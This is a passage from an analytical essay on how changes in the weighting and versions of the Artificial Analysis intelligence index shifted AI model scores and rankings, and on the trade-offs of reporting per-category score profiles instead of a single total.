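Every model's score fell by 12 to 14 points in about a week, although none of the models had become worse at anything. A good part of the drop came from the new edition of Terminal-Bench, on which Fable 5.1 scored 52.0 percent, compared with 91.4 percent on the old one. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10 percent, so this change alone took almost 4 points off the model's total. A score of 53 therefore means little without the version number.

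No model in the table overtook another, but Fable 5, which had tied with Muse Spark 1.3 on the first version, was two points ahead on the second. Removing the banking test may have contributed to this gap, because Muse Spark 1.3 had the best result of any model on that test, 52 percent.

The scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show the effect of the tests more clearly. Astra came second to Fable 5.1 on version 4.2 of the index, and the two tied at 53 on version 4.3, although no weight had changed. The new Terminal-Bench partly explains the tie, because Astra's 59.1 percent on it earned 0.7 more index points than Fable 5.1's result did.

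The tied models also have different strengths. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. Moving ten percentage points of weight from SciCode to Terminal-Bench would improve Astra's position relative to Fable 5.1 by at least 0.7 points, and the reverse would favour Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of economically valuable tasks.

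Version 5.0 followed in October. It dropped that test and SciCode, and weighted knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks at 25 percent each. Artificial Analysis' later listing, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, gives Astra a score of 57, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Fable a score of 50. If both scores are from version 5, the two models went from a tie to a seven-point gap.

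Artificial Analysis says it changed its index in September to bring it closer to real work, prevent gaming, and replace tests that had become too easy. Only the first reason is about which tasks matter. A company that needs science questions answered still needs them answered after every leading model can do it. Dropping a science test because it is too easy makes the index better at separating those models, but the index then partly measures which tasks they still do badly.

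Preventing gaming also conflicts with declaring a range of tasks. When tasks are kept private so that developers can't train on them, outsiders can't fully check what those tasks cover. Tests with private questions or answers had 45 percent of the weight in version 4.3, up from 40 percent in version 4.2.

Some comparisons are less sensitive to how the tests are weighted. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* shows Muse Spark ahead on all ten tests listed, so no reweighting of those results could put Claude Sonnet 5 ahead. On the tests scored in percent, the lead ranges from 5 points on SciCode to 28 on Terminal-Bench. However, the index splits one of the ten, a test of factual knowledge, into separate scores for accuracy and for avoiding false answers, so a complete check would need both.

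### Profiles of scores

An examiner can publish a score for each kind of task and let readers choose the weights. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language-model designs lists such scores alongside the total from Artificial Analysis. Its entry for Mistral Large 4 gives a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. Someone who wants help with office documents learns more from the knowledge-work score than from the total. Depending on the weights, the model's overall score could be anywhere from 13.0 to 40.6.

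A profile still contains weights. Raschka's coding score weights one test at 60 percent and another at 40 percent, as the index does. He warns readers not to reconstruct the official total from his four numbers, because Artificial Analysis freezes some of the ratings used in the total, while the published ratings can change later.

The main drawback of reporting a profile of scores is that it often doesn't rank the models. Suppose two models are equally good overall and each has an even chance of winning any given test. With two tests, one model wins both half of the time, but with ten, one model wins them all only once in 512 comparisons. Real results are more consistent, since a model that is good at one test tends to be good at others, but longer profiles still leave more pairs of models unranked. They also give every developer more categories in which to claim first place. A buyer who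 can afford only one model has to combine the scores somehow, which means giving the tests weights, even if the buyer never writes them down.
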